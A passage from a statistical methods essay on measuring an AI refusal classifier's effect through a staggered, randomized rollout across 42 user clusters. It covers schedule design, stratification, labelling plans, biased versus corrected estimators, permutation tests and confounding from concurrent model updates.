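Starting slowly for one fortnight reduces precision only slightly. If the company starts with one cluster and catches up in period 3, the variance is 6% above the best possible. The cautious ramp is imprecise because it stays slow through the middle of the study, when the treated and waiting groups should be close to equal in size.

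The fast start is the cautious ramp with the periods in reverse order and the clusters with and without the classifier swapped. If the effect is constant, reversing a schedule in this way doesn't change its precision, a symmetry that *Optimal designs for incomplete stepped wedge trials* (Hooper and Girling, 2026) uses in its proofs. The two schedules are therefore equally precise, but the fast start adds 78% fewer harmful completions.

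Which schedule is more cautious depends on what the company fears. If it is confident that the classifier prevents serious harm and worries mainly about software faults, it can test one cluster for a day or two and then start half of the clusters. If it suspects that the classifier blocks far too many harmless requests for the good it does, a slow start protects more people. The company can't measure how the effect fades with either schedule, because by period 6 the fast start has only one cluster still waiting and the cautious ramp has only one cluster with ten weeks of exposure. A company that needs to measure fading should run a short test for faults, then use nearly equal waves or make the first and last waves larger.

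### Balancing the waves before the draw

Chance alone can produce very uneven waves. Suppose Portuguese speakers make up most of six clusters, and in period 5 a new jailbreak adds 100 harmful completions per 100,000 conversations in those six, whether or not they have the classifier. With six equal waves, 28 clusters have the classifier in that period and 14 are waiting. About one in 12 simple random draws puts at least four of the six Portuguese-speaking clusters in the waiting group. If exactly four are waiting, the jailbreak raises the average rate per 100,000 conversations by 29 in the waiting group and by only 7 in the group with the classifier. A classifier that prevents 30 harmful completions per 100,000 conversations would then appear to prevent about 51 in that two-week period.

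The company can avoid this by *stratifying*, or sorting similar clusters into sets before the draw and spreading each set over all the waves. Xiong and colleagues show that the best schedule for the whole study is also best within each set. With six waves, sets of six clusters are convenient because each start date gets one cluster from every set. The six Portuguese-speaking clusters could form one set. If 12 clusters contain business customers who reach the model through an API, the company could rank those by past rate of harmful completions and divide them into two sets. It could rank and divide the other 24 into four sets in the same way. Each wave then gets seven clusters, one from each set, and the jailbreak adds 14 to the average rate in both groups.

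Region and product matter because news, holidays and software changes often affect one region or product and not another. The past harm rate matters because clusters with a lot of misuse probably react more strongly to a new jailbreak, and the analysis does not remove this difference in reaction. It already removes lasting differences between clusters, so balancing their levels alone would gain little.

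Researchers can find such patterns in logs from before launch, even when nobody knows their cause. In the flu data, Xiong and colleagues used past records to find areas where flu tended to rise and fall together, sorted the areas into two to four groups, and staggered the treatment within each group. This reduced the number of areas they needed by a further 20%.

Too many sets would leave too few clusters in each to cover all six waves. For example, three regions, two products and three levels of past harm would make 18 sets, with an average of 2.3 clusters in each. Xiong and colleagues also warn that very fine stratification can lower precision. The company should keep only the few characteristics that best predicted swings in its past data.

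A short program can make the draw by shuffling the six clusters in each set and giving them the six start dates in order. About 10^20 schedules are possible, all equally likely, and the random order also tends to balance characteristics that nobody recorded. The company should fix the list of clusters and sets before it obtains the random seed (the number that determines the shuffle), and the seed should come from a source that nobody involved controls, such as the next national lottery result. Otherwise someone could try several seeds and keep the schedule they liked best.

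Some schedules may be unworkable. For example, the support team might be unable to handle the two largest business clusters starting in the same fortnight. The company should write down a rule excluding such schedules before the draw, then choose at random among the rest. The analyst needs to know the rule, because it changes how likely each pair of clusters is to start together. Xiong and colleagues also describe schedules that adapt to early results, but the draw here fixes every start date before the launch.

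### Labelling only the most informative cluster-periods

The company can divide its 588,000 labels unevenly among the 294 cluster-periods, because some cluster-periods are much more informative than others. The most informative are usually those just before and just after a cluster starts. A *staircase design* collects data only in a short window around each cluster's start date, so the sampled cluster-periods form a staircase on the launch grid.

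With a window of one period on each side, the company would label 84 cluster-periods, 71% fewer than in the full stepped-wedge design. *Optimal cohort Staircase designs* (Pain and Singh, 2026) calculates the resulting loss of power for a seven-period trial. Compared with the full design, power was at most 10% lower for the smaller of the two effects tested and less than 1% lower for the larger.

Those figures understate how much precision the staircase loses, because a design with nearly 100% power can lose a lot of precision before its power drops noticeably. In Pain and Singh's cost comparison, a staircase with 30 clusters in a nine-period trial was only as precise as a full design with 13 to 15. Medical researchers can use the money they save on measurement to recruit more hospitals, and at the prices Pain and Singh assumed, the narrow staircase still cost 11% to 24% less. An AI company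 that has already divided its users into 42 clusters cannot add more clusters as easily.

However, it can use the saved labels in the remaining cluster-periods. The table below assumes that the effect is constant and that a quarter of the variance between clusters is temporary.

| Labelling plan for the 42-group launch | Total labels | Standard error, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 in every cluster-period | 588,000 | 6.8 |
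| 2,000 in the periods just before and after each start | 168,000 | 8.9 |
| 7,000 in the periods just before and after each start | 588,000 | 5.6 |

For the same number of labels, the staircase reduces the standard error from 6.8 to 5.6. The reduction is this large here because sampling error is larger than the differences between clusters. If a cheap grader could label every conversation, the company would not need to limit the number of labels and should use all the data.

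Hooper and Girling studied the general question of which clusters should provide data in which periods, and solved it for two periods. The best plan depends on the correlation between a cluster's results in one period and the next. Below 0.866, it is a "dog-leg", in which some clusters provide data before and after they start, others only in period 1, when they already have the treatment, and others only in period 2, when they still lack it. Above 0.866, observing every cluster in both periods is better. In their example of a free breakfast programme in schools, a dog-leg needed 84 school visits, compared with 176 for a design that visited every school in both years.

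For more periods, there is only a conjecture based on a computer search. It says that a staircase is the best plan at low correlations, and that at high correlations the company should also collect data from the earliest wave at the end of the study and from the latest wave at the beginning. In the running example, the correlation is only about 0.26 with 2,000 labels per cluster-period, which favours the plain staircase. The correlation would be 0.68 if the company graded everything.

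Pain and Singh add that waves of equal size are rarely the best choice for a staircase. With a narrow window, weak correlation favours larger middle waves and strong correlation favours larger outer ones. The gains are small, though. When they recalculated a trial with 22 centres and 11 waves, the best allocation reduced the variance by 0.4% to 5.3%.

For a refusal classifier, the narrow staircase has a serious drawback that unequal waves cannot fix. It covers only the first fortnight of each cluster's time with the classifier, so it cannot show whether attackers learn to evade the classifier or estimate the average effect over ten weeks. A window of two periods on each side of the start would extend this to four weeks. If the company keeps the conversations, the choice is less final than in a medical trial, where nobody can go back to measure last month's patients. The company can first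 label the cluster-periods around each start for an early estimate of the immediate effect, then label the later ones to follow the effect over time.

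## Estimating the effect

At the end of the 14 weeks the company has 294 harm rates, one for each of 42 clusters in each of seven periods, and must use them to estimate the classifier's effect. Random start dates make a fair comparison possible, but the company can still choose an analysis that compares the clusters unfairly. The usual regression for staggered launches can make a classifier that reduces harm appear to increase it.

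### One number for the whole launch

The Hussey and Hughes model, introduced earlier for calculating power, is an immediate-effect model, which uses a single number θ for the classifier's effect at every exposure time. It has the advantages of producing one estimate and being easy to fit with standard software. In the 42-group launch, its estimate also has at most half the variance of estimates from models that let the effect vary with exposure time, provided that the effect is constant.

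The assumption is doubtful for a refusal classifier, whose effect may fade as people find workarounds or build as they give up trying. Kenny and colleagues worked out what the model estimates in that case, for launches with equal waves in which every cluster has the treatment by the end. On average, the estimate is a weighted sum of the effects at each exposure time. With Q waves, the effect in a cluster's kth period of use gets the weight

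weight(k) = 6(k − Q − 1) × [(1 + 2φQ)k − (1 + φ + φQ)Q] ÷ [Q(Q + 1)(φQ² + 2Q − φQ − 2)]

Here φ is the reliability calculated earlier, about 0.91 if the company grades every conversation and clusters differ only in lasting ways. The weights always add up to 1, so the estimate is right on average if the effect is constant. But some weights are negative, including the one on the longest exposure whenever φ is above zero.

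The table applies the formula to the launch's six waves. The effects are changes in harmful completions per 100,000 conversations, so a negative effect means less harm.

| Fortnight of use | Weight | Effect that fades | Effect that builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.742 | −30 | 0 |
| Second | 0.390 | −20 | 0 |
| Third | 0.130 | −12 | −6 |
| Fourth | −0.040 | −6 | −12 |
| Fifth | −0.118 | −2 | −20 |
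| Sixth | −0.105 | 0 | −30 |
| True average | | −11.7 | −11.3 |
| Immediate-effect estimate | | −31.2 | +5.2 |

The two classifiers prevent almost the same amount of harm over twelve weeks. For the one whose effect fades, the model's estimate is nearly three times too large, and larger than the effect in any single fortnight. For the one whose effect builds, the estimate is +5.2, an apparent increase in harm, although the classifier never increases harm. The standard error calculated earlier for this model is 1.6, so this estimate is more than three standard errors from zero, and a company that trusted it would withdraw a classifier that was working better every fortnight.

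### Where the negative weights come from

The model compares clusters that are just starting to use the classifier with clusters that already have it. In the case where the effect builds, the rate is 60 wherever the classifier is off. The last wave starts in period 7, and its rate stays at 60 because the classifier does nothing in its first fortnight. From period 6 to period 7, the first wave goes from its fifth fortnight of use to its sixth, and its rate falls from 40 to 30. The model assumes that the first wave's effect hasn't changed, so it treats the fall of 10 as a period effect that hit every cluster. The last wave's rate would then have fallen to 50 without the classifier. It stayed at 60, so the classifier appears to have added 10 harmful completions.

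When the effect fades, the error is in the opposite direction. The last wave falls by 30 in period 7, while the first wave rises by 2 because its remaining protection disappears, so the comparison gives −32.

The same thing appears in the arithmetic behind the launch schedules, which takes each 0 or 1 in the grid, subtracts its cluster average and its period average, and adds back the average of the whole grid. For the first wave in period 7, the result is 1 − 6/7 − 1 + 1/2 = −0.36. These clusters have the classifier, but they enter the calculation with a minus sign, as waiting clusters do.

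Grading more conversations makes the problem worse because it raises φ. With 2,000 labels per cluster-period, φ is about 0.26 and the estimate for the building effect is +2. If the company grades every conversation and a quarter of the variance between clusters is temporary, φ is 0.68 and the estimate is about +5, almost the same as in the table.

An analyst can remove the negative weights by fitting the model as if a cluster's rates in different periods were unrelated, which sets φ to zero. The six weights are then 0.43, 0.29, 0.17, 0.09, 0.03 and 0. The estimates become −21 for the fading effect and −2.6 for the building effect. Both have the right sign but are still far from the true averages.

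Kenny and colleagues found a similar result when they reanalysed a real trial, in which 12 Australian hospital wards lost their weekend allied-health services, such as physiotherapy, in a random order. The immediate-effect model estimated an increase of 0.11 in the logarithm of length of stay, or about 12%. A model with a separate effect for each exposure time gave an average increase of 0.23, or about 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.33, which excluded the first estimate. This trial also had seven periods and six waves, and Halkiewicz and Alexeev calculate weights for it that nearly match those in the table: 0.744, 0.395, 0.123, −0.038, −0.106 and −0.118. The estimated effects mostly grew with exposure, from 0.14 in the first period to 0.32 in the fifth, so the negative weights pulled the immediate-effect estimate below all six effects.

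In the Washington State trial of treating patients' partners, the choice of model changed the direction of the result. The odds ratio for infection was 0.95 (a slight benefit) with the immediate-effect model and 1.17 (a slight harm) with the separate-effects model. Both intervals included 1, so neither analysis showed that the programme had an effect.

### How much variation the model can tolerate

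No effect is perfectly constant, so we need to know how much variation makes the immediate-effect model misleading. Halkiewicz and Alexeev measure variation by the root-mean-square distance of the effects from their average, and calculate how large it can be before a nominal 95% confidence interval contains the true average less than 90% of the time. At realistic correlations, in a launch where everyone ends up treated, the limit is only about 12% to 16% of the effect that the launch has 80% power to detect.

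Applied to the 42-group launch, with full grading and some temporary differences between clusters, their formula gives 13%. The launch can detect a fall of 8.2 harmful completions per 100,000, so it can tolerate variation of 13% of that, or about 1 per 100,000. In the gentler fade from earlier examples, prevented completions fall from 30 in the first fortnight to 18 in the fifth. If they fall to 15 in the sixth, the variation is about five times what the launch can tolerate. The immediate-effect estimate is then 31, but the true average over the six fortnights is 22.5. With a standard error of 2.9, the confidence interval would contain the true average less than one time in five.

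Adding clusters lowers the tolerance in absolute terms, because a narrower interval around a biased estimate is less likely to contain the true effect. It doesn't increase the tolerance as a share of the detectable effect either. Leaving some clusters untreated until the study ends helps a little. In a design with 24 clusters and five periods, holding back eight raised the tolerance from 13% to 21%. A two-arm test with a baseline period doesn't have the problem. All its treated clusters have the same exposure time in any given period, and the untreated arm provides a comparison throughout, so the immediate-effect model weights every exposure time equally.

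A company that is confident the effect varies only slightly could keep the immediate-effect model and widen its interval to allow for the worst bias that such variation could cause. Halkiewicz and Alexeev find that, in five-period designs, this gives a shorter interval than estimating separate effects only if the variation is below roughly 27% of the detectable effect. In the gentle fade, the variation is about 60%. Kenny and colleagues recommend against using the immediate-effect model as a main analysis unless knowledge of the treatment justifies its assumption. That assumption is hard to justify for a refusal classifier when people want to defeat it.

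### A separate effect for each fortnight

The most direct repair is to replace θ with one number for each exposure time:

outcome = cluster level + period effect + effect of the kth fortnight of use (if the classifier is on) + noise

The analyst fits this model, gets six estimates, and averages those that belong to the chosen interval. The standard error of the average must account for the covariances between the estimates, which standard software reports. If the effect depends only on exposure time, the average is right whatever the shape of the curve. Its mean over repeated launches would be −11.7 and −11.3 for the two classifiers in the table.

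The company's primary result is the average over the first ten weeks, which is −14.0 for the fading effect and −7.6 for the building one. This average differs from the twelve-week figure. *Sample Size Calculations for Stepped Wedge Designs* notes that a power calculation for this model needs only one extra input, the weight on each exposure time. The software package swCRTdesign does the calculation.

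Analysts can recover some precision by making assumptions about the shape of the curve. One version of the model assumes that the effect stops changing after a certain point and pools the data from then on. In the Australian trial, Kenny and colleagues assumed that this happened halfway through, and the estimated average effect fell from 0.23 to 0.19. They had no independent reason for the assumption and used it only as an illustration. Another version assumes that the curve only rises or only falls. Its estimate of the long-term effect in the same trial went from 0.23 to 0.30 when they changed the prior distribution, so they recommend it only for exploration. Allowing the whole curve to be higher in some clusters than in others is safer. In their simulations, this did little harm when clusters responded alike and helped considerably when they did not.

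Assuming the wrong curve for how effects change with exposure causes more error when two mitigations, such as a refusal classifier and an age check, launch in the same staggered rollout. Levy and Yamal (2026), in *A Framework for Parametric Time-Varying Treatment Effects*, find that effects that change with exposure can multiply the number of clusters such a launch needs. Wrongly assuming constant effects causes particularly large errors in the estimated interaction between the two mitigations.

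### Comparing only with clusters still waiting

Economists reached a different repair after finding the same problem in their own regressions. They avoid the bad comparisons altogether. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2021) take one wave and one period at a time, and compare the wave's change since just before its start with the change over the same interval among clusters that are still waiting:

effect = (wave's rate now − wave's rate just before its start) − (waiting clusters' rate now − their rate at that same earlier time)

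Suppose the effect builds as in the table, and a jailbreak adds 20 harmful completions per 100,000 in every cluster in period 5. The first wave is then in its fourth fortnight of use, so its rate is 60 + 20 − 12 = 68, up from 60 in period 1. The rate in the 14 waiting clusters has risen from 60 to 80. The estimate is 8 − 20 = −12, the true effect in the fourth fortnight, and it uses no data from the other treated waves.

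Sun and Abraham (2021) use a narrower comparison group. If every unit eventually gets the treatment, they compare each wave only with the last one. In a randomised launch, this throws away data. In period 2 the comparison group would have seven clusters instead of the 35 available, which raises the variance of that comparison by two-thirds. In period 6 the two methods use the same comparison group, because only the last wave is still waiting.

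Either method gives the fifteen estimates described at the start. A plain average of them gives more weight to early effects, because five of the estimates are for the first fortnight of use and only one is for the fifth fortnight. To estimate the ten-week average, the analyst should average the estimates within each fortnight of use and then average the five results.

| Analysis | Fading effect | Building effect |
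|---|---|---|
| True average over ten weeks | −14.0 | −7.6 |
| Fifteen comparisons, averaged within each fortnight first | −14.0 | −7.6 |
| Fifteen comparisons, plain average | −18.7 | −4.1 |
| Immediate-effect model, treating periods as unrelated | −21.2 | −2.6 |
| Immediate-effect model, φ = 0.91 | −31.2 | +5.2 |

### Giving the past the right weight

Callaway and Sant'Anna's method subtracts the entire earlier gap between a wave and the waiting clusters. This is necessary when nobody randomised the start dates, because the groups may have differed from the beginning. When the dates are random, the earlier gap is due only to chance, and Roth and Sant'Anna show that subtracting all of it can add more noise than it removes.

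Their two-period formula, given earlier, subtracts only β times that gap. Suppose the treated clusters were 4 above the waiting ones before the start and are 27 below them after it. The estimate is −27 if β is 0, −29.7 if β is 0.68, and −31 if β is 1. If the classifier has the same effect in every cluster, the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1 + β² − 2βr, where r is the correlation between a cluster's rates in the two periods, so the variance is smallest when β equals r.

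| Correlation between periods | Ignore the past (β = 0) | Subtract the whole gap (β = 1) | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 (2,000 labels per cluster-period) | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.93 |
| 0.68 (everything graded, some temporary differences) | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 0.91 (everything graded, only lasting differences) | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Subtracting the whole gap is much worse than ignoring the past when there are few labels, but close to the best choice with full grading. An analyst who doesn't know the correlation can estimate β from the data.

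Roth and Sant'Anna extend this to staggered launches. The analyst first chooses the average to estimate, for example the ten-week effect, and calculates it from simple differences between treated and waiting clusters in the same period. The analyst then calculates one or more gaps between the same waves before either had started. The best β is the covariance between the main estimate and the earlier gap, divided by the variance of the earlier gap. With several earlier gaps, the calculation is the same but uses matrices. The methods of Callaway and Sant'Anna and of Sun and Abraham are special cases with β fixed at 1.

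The company should analyse cluster rates, not individual conversations, because it drew start dates for clusters. Roth and Sant'Anna found that confidence intervals could be much too narrow when the analysis used many earlier gaps, and they advise keeping the number of gaps small relative to the square root of the number of units. That square root is about 6.5 for 42 clusters, so one combined gap is sensible. In Roth and Sant'Anna's smallest simulations, with 25 units in each of two groups, the 95% intervals contained the true effect 92% to 94% of the time. Each wave in this launch has only seven clusters, so the company should first try the analysis on past data with imaginary start dates.

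### Shuffling the start dates

A *permutation test* can check whether the classifier had any effect even when there are few clusters. The analyst divides the estimate by its standard error. A program then redraws the start dates by the same lottery, leaves all 294 rates unchanged, and recalculates the ratio using the new dates. It repeats this a thousand times. The p-value is the share of redraws in which the ratio is at least as far from zero as the ratio from the actual dates.

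If the classifier changed nothing in any cluster, the 294 rates would have been the same whatever dates the lottery produced. The real dates are then one of many equally likely draws, so the chance that they land in the most extreme 5% is at most 5%. This holds for eight regions as well as for 42 clusters.

The claim that a classifier changed nothing in any cluster is stronger than the claim that it had no effect on average, since it might reduce harm in some clusters and increase it in others. In that case, a permutation test on the raw estimate can be invalid for the average effect. Roth and Sant'Anna prove that dividing the estimate by its standard error makes the test valid for the average effect too, but only when the number of units is large.

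The redraws must follow the same procedure as the actual lottery. If the company sorted its clusters into sets of six and assigned one cluster in each set to each start date, the program has to shuffle dates within those sets. The simplest way to calculate a standard error for a stratified launch is to analyse each set separately and pool the results, but that won't work here because it requires at least two clusters per start date in every set. The permutation test doesn't have this requirement, so the analyst can calculate the standard error as if there were no sets, provided that every redraw uses the same formula.

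However, a permutation test does not correct a bad estimate. If an analyst applied it to the immediate-effect model in the case where the effect builds over time, a small p-value would be correct, because the classifier does have an effect, but the estimate of +5 would still have the wrong sign.

### Police training in Chicago

A staggered rollout in the Chicago police shows how much the choice of analysis can matter. The department trained officers in *procedural justice*, which means treating people with respect and neutrality and explaining decisions, and randomly assigned their training dates. Wood, Tyler and Papachristos reported in 2020 that the training greatly reduced complaints against officers and the use of force. The findings influenced debates about policing.

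While reanalysing the data, Roth and Sant'Anna found an error that had inflated the estimates. The original analysis had not adjusted for large differences in size between the groups of officers who trained in different months. They corrected the error with the original researchers, using Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. The effect on complaints was no longer statistically significant, and the effect on force was borderline. But the confidence intervals were so wide that the training could have had almost no effect or a large one.

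They then applied their own estimator to 5,537 officers over 72 months. The table gives the plain average effect as a percentage of the level before training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Callaway and Sant'Anna's method | Roth and Sant'Anna's method |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | −16% (−33% to +1%) | −5% (−13% to +4%) |
| Complaints that investigators upheld | +2% (−75% to +79%) | −15% (−33% to +2%) |
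| Use of force | −25% (−46% to −4%) | −18% (−32% to −3%) |

The more efficient analysis had standard errors 1.4 to 8.4 times smaller across these outcomes and three ways of averaging. For complaints, it ruled out reductions of more than 13%, while the corrected analysis could rule out only those of more than 33%. It halved the standard error for complaints, which would normally take four times as much data. Part of the gain probably came from complaints being rare. An officer received about one every 19 months, so a single month's record is a poor guide to the next, and subtracting all of it adds mostly noise. Harmful completions in a small labelled sample are also rare enough that one period's count is a poor guide to the next.

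The result for force is less secure. Some officers may have volunteered to train before their assigned date, mostly towards the end of the programme, and a more precise estimator does not remove the bias this could cause. When Roth and Sant'Anna left out everyone trained in the final year, the estimated reduction in force was smaller and no longer significant. In that smaller sample, the groups also differed in their use of force before training by more than chance would easily explain, though they ran many such checks and one could fail by chance.

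In the same simulations, Sun and Abraham's narrower comparison gave an estimate whose standard deviation was 3 to 7 times that of the efficient method. This was because the comparison group included only the officers trained in the final month, who were fewer than 1% of the total.

### Exposure time or calendar time

So far the effect has depended on how long a cluster has had the classifier. It may depend on the date instead. Suppose the classifier prevents 30 harmful completions per 100,000 in periods 2 to 4, and then a new jailbreak reduces this to 10 in every cluster that has it, however long ago the cluster started. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (by Lee, Turner and Kenny) shows that the immediate-effect model copes fairly well with this. Its weight on the effect in period j is

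weight(j) = 6(j − 1)(Q + 1 − j) ÷ [Q(Q + 1)(Q − 1)]

With six waves, the weights for periods 2 to 6 are 0.14, 0.23, 0.26, 0.23 and 0.14. All are positive, and the middle of the launch gets the most weight. The estimate would be 22.6 prevented completions, compared with a plain average of 22 over the five periods.

The model with a separate effect for each exposure time does much worse when the effect depends on calendar time, because no exposure time has a single effect. Lee, Turner and Kenny simulated trials with 18 clusters and ten periods in which a positive effect shrank over calendar time from 6 to 0 and averaged 1.3. The exposure-time model gave a negative average. They also simulated an effect that grew with exposure time from 0 to 6 and averaged 2.8. The model with a separate effect for each calendar period and the immediate-effect model both gave negative averages. An analyst who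 confuses exposure time with calendar time can therefore get the wrong sign even with a flexible model.

The Australian hospital trial shows how hard it is to choose between calendar time and exposure time. The estimated increase in length of stay is about 12% when averaged over calendar time and about 26% when averaged over exposure time. Lee, Turner and Kenny compared the models by AIC, a measure of fit in which lower is better, and the calendar-time model scored nearly 6,000 points lower. Halkiewicz and Alexeev reproduced such a gap to two decimal places by leaving the final period's 2,064 admissions out of the calendar-time model only. When they fitted the models to the same data, the advantage shrank to between 8 and 18 points, which they read as a moderate preference that doesn't settle the matter. Lee, Turner and Kenny advise choosing the time scale from prior knowledge, not from model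 fit.

We expect a refusal classifier's effect to change with both time since rollout and calendar time, because individual users learn with exposure and new jailbreaks arrive on particular dates. This is a strong reason to prefer the comparisons with waiting clusters, which don't require choosing between the two clocks. The company can arrange its fifteen estimates in a grid, as shown here for the fading effect.

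| Wave | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Period 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts in period 2 | −30 | −20 | −12 | −6 | −2 |
| Starts in period 3 | | −30 | −20 | −12 | −6 |
| Starts in period 4 | | | −30 | −20 | −12 |
| Starts in period 5 | | | | −30 | −20 |
| Starts in period 6 | | | | | −30 |

The numbers are equal along each diagonal if the effect depends on exposure time, as they are here, and equal down each column if it depends on calendar time. Real estimates would be much noisier. Even with full grading, the comparison of the first and last waves in period 6 has a standard error of about 10 per 100,000, so a single cell can't distinguish an effect of −2 from one of −12. Averages along diagonals and down columns are less noisy, and an abrupt change across a whole column would suggest that something happened on that date.

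### After the last cluster starts

The grid of estimates stops at period 6 because every cluster has the classifier by period 7, which leaves none for comparison. Suppose the rate of harmful completions in period 7 is 30 in all 42 clusters. The rate might have been 60 without the classifier. Or the classifier may be preventing nothing, and interest in dangerous help may have halved that fortnight. The 42 rates would be the same in either case, so averaging them can't show which explanation is right.

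Halkiewicz and Alexeev prove a general version of this. If an analysis allows for arbitrary period effects, data from a period in which every cluster has the treatment can identify only the differences in effect between waves. Adding the same amount to every wave's effect would fit the data equally well, so the data cannot determine the effect in any single wave or any weighted average of the waves' effects with positive weights.

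The exposure-time model still estimates the effect in the sixth fortnight of use, which occurs only in period 7, by combining comparisons from different periods. When the effect builds, the first wave, in its sixth fortnight, has a rate of 30 in period 7, and the last wave, in its first fortnight, has a rate of 60. The sixth fortnight's effect must therefore be 30 stronger than the first's. Comparisons with waiting clusters in earlier periods give an effect of 0 for the first fortnight, so the estimate for the sixth is −30.

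The chain is valid only if the effect depends on exposure time alone. Suppose a jailbreak in period 7 weakens the classifier by 10 in every cluster. The rates become 40 and 70, but the gap between them is still 30. The model attributes the extra 10 to a period effect and still estimates −30, although the true effect is now −20. Collecting data for longer doesn't help, because every later period has the same problem.

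If seven clusters went without the classifier through period 7, the company could still compare treated and untreated clusters directly in that period. With the six waves unchanged, it could estimate 21 effects instead of 15, including the first wave's effect in its sixth fortnight, without assuming whether the effect depends on calendar time or on time since rollout.

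## When the product, the users and the safeguard change during the rollout

Over 14 weeks, an AI company will probably replace its main model, edit the model's standing instructions, gain and lose users, and retrain the classifier. Comparisons with waiting clusters work well under some of these changes but poorly under others.

### Common and uneven changes

A change that hits every cluster equally does no damage, because the period effect absorbs it, as with the jailbreak that added 20 harmful completions per 100,000 conversations everywhere. When a change hits some clusters more than others, the period effect absorbs only part of it, and the rest ends up in the comparison:

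error in (rate with classifier − rate without) = size of the change × (share of treated clusters it hits − share of waiting clusters it hits)

Random start dates make the two shares equal on average, so a change unrelated to the schedule adds noise to the estimate but does not bias it. If a change follows the schedule, it does cause bias, and adding more clusters does not reduce that bias.

An analyst who ignores a change over time can mistake it for an effect of the treatment, even when the change affects every cluster alike. *Guidance for Addressing Individual Time Effects* (Basten, Ickstadt and Timmesfeld, 2026) describes a Dutch trial of a new kind of care for frail older people, which reached 35 clusters in four steps over two years. Mental health scores rose during the trial whichever care people received. The unadjusted analysis showed a strong benefit, which disappeared when the analysts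 adjusted for time. Basten and colleagues note that such changes usually affect all clusters alike, but a flu epidemic, for example, can reach one doctor's practice earlier than another.

"Equally" here means by the same number, not the same percentage. If a new model doubles the rate of harmful completions everywhere, the usual 30 with the classifier and 60 without it become 60 and 120. The period effect absorbs the rise in the waiting clusters, but the classifier now prevents 60 harmful completions instead of 30. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* distinguishes between events that change the outcome and events that change the treatment's effect, and the doubling does both. The estimate of 60 is correct for that fortnight, so the company should report it separately from earlier estimates and not treat it as an error.

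| Change during the rollout | Clusters it hits | Consequence for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New model for everyone on one day | All | None, unless the classifier works better or worse with the new model |
| New model or instructions for one product | Those that use the product | Noise, which balancing products across waves removes |
| New model for early waves first | Mostly those with the classifier | Bias |
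| School holidays, exams, local news | Those in some countries | Noise |
| Worldwide news | All, if interest rises equally | None |
| A new way round the classifier | Only those with the classifier | A real fall in the effect |
| Fast growth in users | None, if new accounts stay out of the analysis | The result describes only people who joined before the launch |
| Users leaving after refusals | Only those with the classifier | Bias, if the analyst counts only those who stay |

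If the product doubles its users in 14 weeks, about half the people using it at the end are outside the study. They may differ from early users in what they ask for and how often the classifier blocks them.

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in the spring of 2026. On 4 March Anthropic reduced how much the model reasoned by default. On 26 March it shipped a bug that made the model keep losing its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added a line to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to make answers shorter. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, and none affected customers using the models through the API. At first, Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal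 variation in user feedback.

Those changes reduced the quality of answers, but a prompt edit could just as easily change how often a model gives dangerous help. Suppose an edit in period 4 adds 20 harmful completions per 100,000 in 30 clusters and does not affect the 12 clusters of API customers. After a simple random draw, the period's comparison would typically be off by about 3 per 100,000 in either direction. If the company stratified by product before the draw, each wave has two API clusters. The error is then zero, because each side of the comparison has 21 clusters and the edit misses six of them. Stratifying has very little downside, but it protects only against changes whose effects differ by the categories the company chose in advance.

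### A model update that follows the classifier

Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts for changes that might make Claude Code less capable. This is a sensible way to catch faults, but more partial launches will overlap as a result. If one of them follows the same schedule as the classifier, the company cannot separate their effects.

Suppose the hypothetical company has a new main model ready in period 4. Its engineers think the new model is riskier, so they release it first to the 14 clusters that already have the classifier, and to the remaining clusters in period 5. The model adds 20 harmful completions per 100,000 conversations in every cluster that uses it.

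| Clusters in period 4 | Number | Classifier | New model | Harmful completions per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started in period 2 or 3 | 14 | Yes | Yes | 50 |
| Started in period 4 | 7 | Yes | No | 30 |
| Still waiting | 21 | No | No | 60 |

The clusters with the classifier average 43.3 harmful completions per 100,000, so it appears to prevent 16.7 instead of 30. The error is 20 × (14/21 − 0), or 13.3. In period 5 every cluster has the new model and the error disappears. When the analyst averages the estimates by fortnight of use, the classifier seems to prevent 30 in the first fortnight, 25 in the second, 23 in the third, and 30 again in the fourth and fifth. The ten-week average of 27.7 is close to the true 30, but the curve makes it look as if users evaded the classifier for a month and then stopped.

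Other schedules distort the estimate much more. If each cluster gets the new model two fortnights after it gets the classifier, the estimated effect falls from 30 to 10 in the third fortnight of use and stays there. Attackers learning to evade the classifier would produce the same pattern. If each cluster gets both on the same day, the estimate is 10 throughout, and no analysis of the rollout can correct it because every cluster always has both or neither.

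A company that records which model answered each conversation can correct for the mildest of these cases. In period 4, it can compare the seven clusters that have just started the safeguard with the 21 still waiting, since all 28 have the old model. This loses two of the fifteen estimates. A simpler option is to release the new model to every cluster on the first day of a period, so that they all change together. If engineers insist on a gradual release, the company can randomize its order separately and treat the update as a second intervention.

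*Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025) examines designs of this kind, including factorial ones, in which some clusters get both interventions. If the analyst assumes a constant effect for each intervention, the estimates are again unevenly weighted averages, the same problem that could reverse the sign of the classifier's estimated effect. The analyst therefore needs to estimate a separate effect of the model update for each fortnight of use, as with the classifier, and has only the same 42 clusters from which to estimate all these effects.

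### How much harm rates change on their own

Freezing the main model for 14 weeks would prevent all this, but it would not keep the rate of harmful completions steady. The best public evidence is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in turn. An AI grader with fixed instructions labelled replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from help with violent crime to lying about the use of tools. The table gives four of the recorded rates, per 100,000 replies.

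| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Hateful content | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
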